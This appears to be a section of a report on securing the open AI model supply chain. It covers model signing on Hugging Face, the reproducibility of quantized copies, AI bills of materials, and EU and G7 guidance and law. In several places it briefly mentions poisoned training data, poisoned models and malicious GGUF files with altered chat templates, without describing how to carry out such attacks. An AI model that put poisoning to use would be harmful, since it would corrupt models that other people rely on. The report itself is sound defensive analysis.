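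Hugging Face has a different option, which lets publishers sign each change to a repository with their own key. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) cite two studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of the site's models used this option. That figure is only a rough guide to how many public models are signed today, because it is old and covers one signing method on one site.

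Voluntary signing also had low uptake on package registries. PyPI used to accept signatures made with publishers' own keys, but dropped the feature because few publishers provided signatures and users couldn't verify many of those provided. Packages on Maven Central, the main registry for Java, are signed because the registry requires it.

Even fewer users check signatures, because common loading tools don't do it for them. In July 2026 Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said he hoped the frameworks PyTorch and JAX would check signatures automatically in the future, and named Ollama as another tool that could add this. On servers that run models, checking "remains manual", according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). One exception is a Kubernetes add-on distributed by Red Hat, which checks a model's signature before the program that uses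 it starts, but only if an administrator has labelled that program for checking.

A badge on a hub's website is more convenient than running a command, but an intruder who controls the hub could fake it.

### Compressed copies

People who run models on their own computers usually download a quantized (compressed) copy, often made by someone other than the original developer. Compression changes the stored weights, so the developer's signature no longer applies. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature proves only who made it, not that it is faithful to the original.

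Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face to see whether an outsider could repeat the compression and get exactly the same file. The original weights and any calibration data (statistics about which weights matter most) were available for 148 of them. Only 19 model cards (publishers' descriptions of their models) gave the version of the compression tool, and none fully recorded how the tool had been built, so none of the 198 repositories had a complete record.

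This is partly the format's fault, since GGUF has no standard field for the tool's build. The missing information matters because some builds calculate a × b + c in one step and round once, while others round after multiplying and again after adding. With three significant digits, the first method gives

1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51 = 1.5129 − 1.51 = 0.0029.

The second method rounds 1.5129 to 1.51 before subtracting and gets 0. Such differences can change how the tool scales a block of weights, and so which numbers it stores.

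Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild the weights in eight files from four repositories. The model cards gave enough information to rebuild only one. After adding two missing details, the rounding setting and the amount of compression for each part of the model, they rebuilt seven of the eight on an ordinary PC processor. Turning off the one-step calculation had no measurable effect on quality in the one model they tested. The publisher also has to provide the calibration data, because recalculating it from the same text gave slightly different numbers.

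This looks like an easy improvement, because publishers would only have to record a few more details. But a perfect match wouldn't show that a model was safe, because if the original was poisoned, the rebuilt copy would be poisoned too and would still match. The researchers also compared only the weights, so their test would miss an altered chat template like those in the malicious GGUF models.

### What a bill of materials records

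A software bill of materials is a "nested inventory" of a program's components, in the words of the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, originally covered ordinary software and later added fields for AI.

| Information | CycloneDX | SPDX 3 |
|---|---|---|
| The model and its weights | A component of type `machine-learning-model`, with file hashes | An AI package, with file hashes |
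| Training data | `datasets` in the model card section | A `trainedOn` link to a dataset |
| Parent model | `ancestors` in the `pedigree` section | An `ancestorOf` link from parent to child |

For the model that sorts customer complaints, the bill of materials would name the downloaded base model, the complaints dataset and the packages used in training. If someone later found poisoned examples in that dataset, a company could search its bills to find every model trained on it. OpenSSF wants to automate this search with a tool called GUAC, which would also generate the bills from signed records made during training.

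The search can only find what publishers have recorded. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that links between models are often implicit and poorly tracked. Ma and colleagues could rarely link one dataset to another, and Liu and Tsai had similar trouble with compressed models. These studies covered model cards, repositories and applications rather than finished bills of materials, but a bill compiled from such sources would have the same gaps.

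Small gaps add up in long model families. If each developer in a chain names the parent model 95% of the time, the chance that a 10-generation chain is complete is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%.

For 40 generations, the length of the longest family that Ma and colleagues reported, it falls to 13%.

A bill of materials can also be false, because a malicious publisher can name a respectable dataset and train on something else. A signature on the bill shows who made the claim, which could matter in a dispute between a company and its supplier, but it doesn't make the claim true.

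The next version of OMS is supposed to hold many signed claims in one file, such as that one model is a compressed copy of another or that a model got a certain score on a test. Maruseac points out that if each claim were simply signed on its own line, someone could delete a line, such as an unfavourable test result, and the remaining signatures would still be valid. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from CoSAI, an industry coalition working with OpenSSF, also aims for records that nobody can alter unnoticed.

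### The case for signing, and the objections

Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that the supply chain for open models already has serious risks and needs protection now. They first propose that publishers sign models through Sigstore and record the signatures in its public log. Users can then use the log to confirm that they have the same version as everyone else, and publishers can check it for signatures they didn't make.

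They also consider the objections that other problems are more urgent, that the tools are still changing too fast, and that any workable solution would cost too much. They answer the second by proposing that hubs, rather than every framework, adopt signing first. The malicious models found on Hugging Face in 2026 lend some support to the first, since the attackers mostly uploaded new models under misleading names instead of altering real ones. But the break-in at Hugging Face that July showed that an intruder can get inside a hub, where altering real models would be much easier.

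Cost is the weakest objection. Almost all the work is hashing the files, and in the researchers' test the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, took about 32 minutes to sign. Its files total 2,276 gigabytes, so the speed was about 1.2 gigabytes a second. The 8-billion version, with 30 gigabytes of files, took only 1.5 seconds, probably because the files were already in the machine's memory. At the slower speed it would take

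30 / 1.2 = 25 seconds,

which is short compared with the time most people need to download it. Hosting the signature costs almost nothing. The larger cost is probably getting thousands of publishers and tool developers to change what they do.

Trade secrecy is a better objection to publishing training data, which many developers treat as confidential. Meiklejohn and colleagues' second proposal tries to address this by having the developer publish a single hash that represents the whole training set. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or wasn't in the set without revealing any others.

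To do this, the developer builds a tree of hashes. A secret function assigns every possible document a place in the tree, and the developer can prove that the place is correct without revealing the function. The place is filled if the document is in the set and empty otherwise. Anyone can check the answer against the published hash. In the researchers' test, building a tree for 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each later proof took a tiny fraction of a second.

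If investigators discovered a poisoned document on the web, they could ask several developers whether they had trained on it. But the tree can only match exact copies. Removing one comma changes a document's hash, so a developer who had trained on the altered copy could truthfully prove that the original wasn't in the training data.

The most serious problem is that a developer could train on a document and leave it out of the tree, so for now anyone relying on a published record of training data mostly has to trust the developer. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest several remedies. The developer could show all the data to a trusted auditor, such as a regulator, but this gives up some secrecy. Mathematical proofs could confirm the training without revealing the data, but nobody has made them practical for large models. Training could also take place in a trusted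 execution environment that signs the record, although researchers have since stolen the signing keys from such hardware.

### Guidance and voluntary standards

Australia's cyber security agency published guidance on AI supply chains on 16 October 2025. It leaves organisations to decide which measures to adopt "based on their own risk assessment" (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2025). The US National Security Agency and agencies from six other countries joined a revised edition in March 2026 (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). New Zealand's agency also issued the guidance, which divides the supply chain into five layers.

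MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the revised Australian guidance recommends quarantining and testing AI data before full use. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* notes that the guidance also refers readers to CycloneDX's bill of materials for machine learning. The guidance is for organisations that develop or buy AI systems and creates no legal duties for publishers or hubs.

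On 12 May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries and the European Commission published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials (G7, 2026). The guidance is voluntary, and the agencies concede that a bill of materials alone is "not sufficient" for security, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. They want organisations to connect the bill to tools that look for known vulnerabilities. That would help with packages, but the tools would usually miss a secretly poisoned model because nobody has reported it. ANSSI, the French agency, expects the document to change as AI does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

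CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) is separate guidance for software in general. The US and its partners issued it on 29 July, and it replaces a US document from 2021.

ETSI's European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, dates from December 2025. An earlier version from April 2025 had 13 principles and 72 more detailed items covering a system's life from design to retirement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI states that the April version was not meant for academics who build AI systems only for research.

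The standard builds partly on a British code of practice, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. The code asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they share and to document where public training data came from. Both requests are sensible, and publishing hashes takes very little effort.

The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it, despite the word "requirements" in its title. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to it. A company can make compliance a condition for its suppliers.

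### Binding law in the EU

Two EU laws cover parts of the AI supply chain. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to software and connected devices sold in the EU, and the AI Act applies to AI systems and general-purpose models. Their duties start on different dates:

| Date | Duties that start |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: records and training-data summaries for new general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reporting vulnerabilities that attackers are using |
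| 2 August 2027 | AI Act: the same records for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties, including bills of materials |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

The EU will require high-risk AI systems to be protected against poisoned training data and poisoned models, among other attacks. In July 2026, it postponed both dates on which its rules for high-risk systems take effect, according to The National Law Review.

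The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to produce a bill of materials in a common machine-readable format. They don't have to publish it, but authorities can ask for it. The bill must cover at least the top-level dependencies, so a manufacturer can comply while leaving out indirect ones, which made up about 98% of an average package's dependencies in the PyPitfall study. Such a bill would have missed LiteLLM wherever it was an indirect dependency.

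The act doesn't mention model signing, but signing is one way to meet its general requirement to protect programs from unauthorised changes. A commercial program that includes a model clearly counts as software, but it is unclear whether a file of weights does on its own.

The act doesn't cover open-source developers who don't make money from their software. Foundations and similar bodies that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as having a security policy and cooperating with authorities, and can't be fined for breaking them. The company that puts an open-source component in its product has most of the responsibility. It must check the component with due care and report any vulnerability it finds to the maintainers. This seems fair because the company earns the money, but a volunteer maintainer may receive many reports and have no one to help fix the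 problems.

The AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer who releases the weights and basic information about the model under a free, open-source licence is exempt from only the first two duties. The exemption doesn't apply to the most powerful models, whose developers also have to protect them against cyberattacks.

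The European Commission's template for the training-data summary asks for the main public datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. The summary would help someone check whether a newspaper's articles were used, but it couldn't reveal 250 poisoned documents scattered over small websites.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model normally takes on these duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuned models on Hugging Face are probably far below that limit, so the act leaves much of the lineage of models unrecorded. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the G7's voluntary bill of materials could help companies meet some of their AI Act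 duties.

Neither law specifically requires hubs to scan or sign models that other people upload, or to check the models' signatures. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's introduction, merely hosting software on an open repository doesn't count as supplying it to the market. A hub that sells software itself can still have duties as a distributor.
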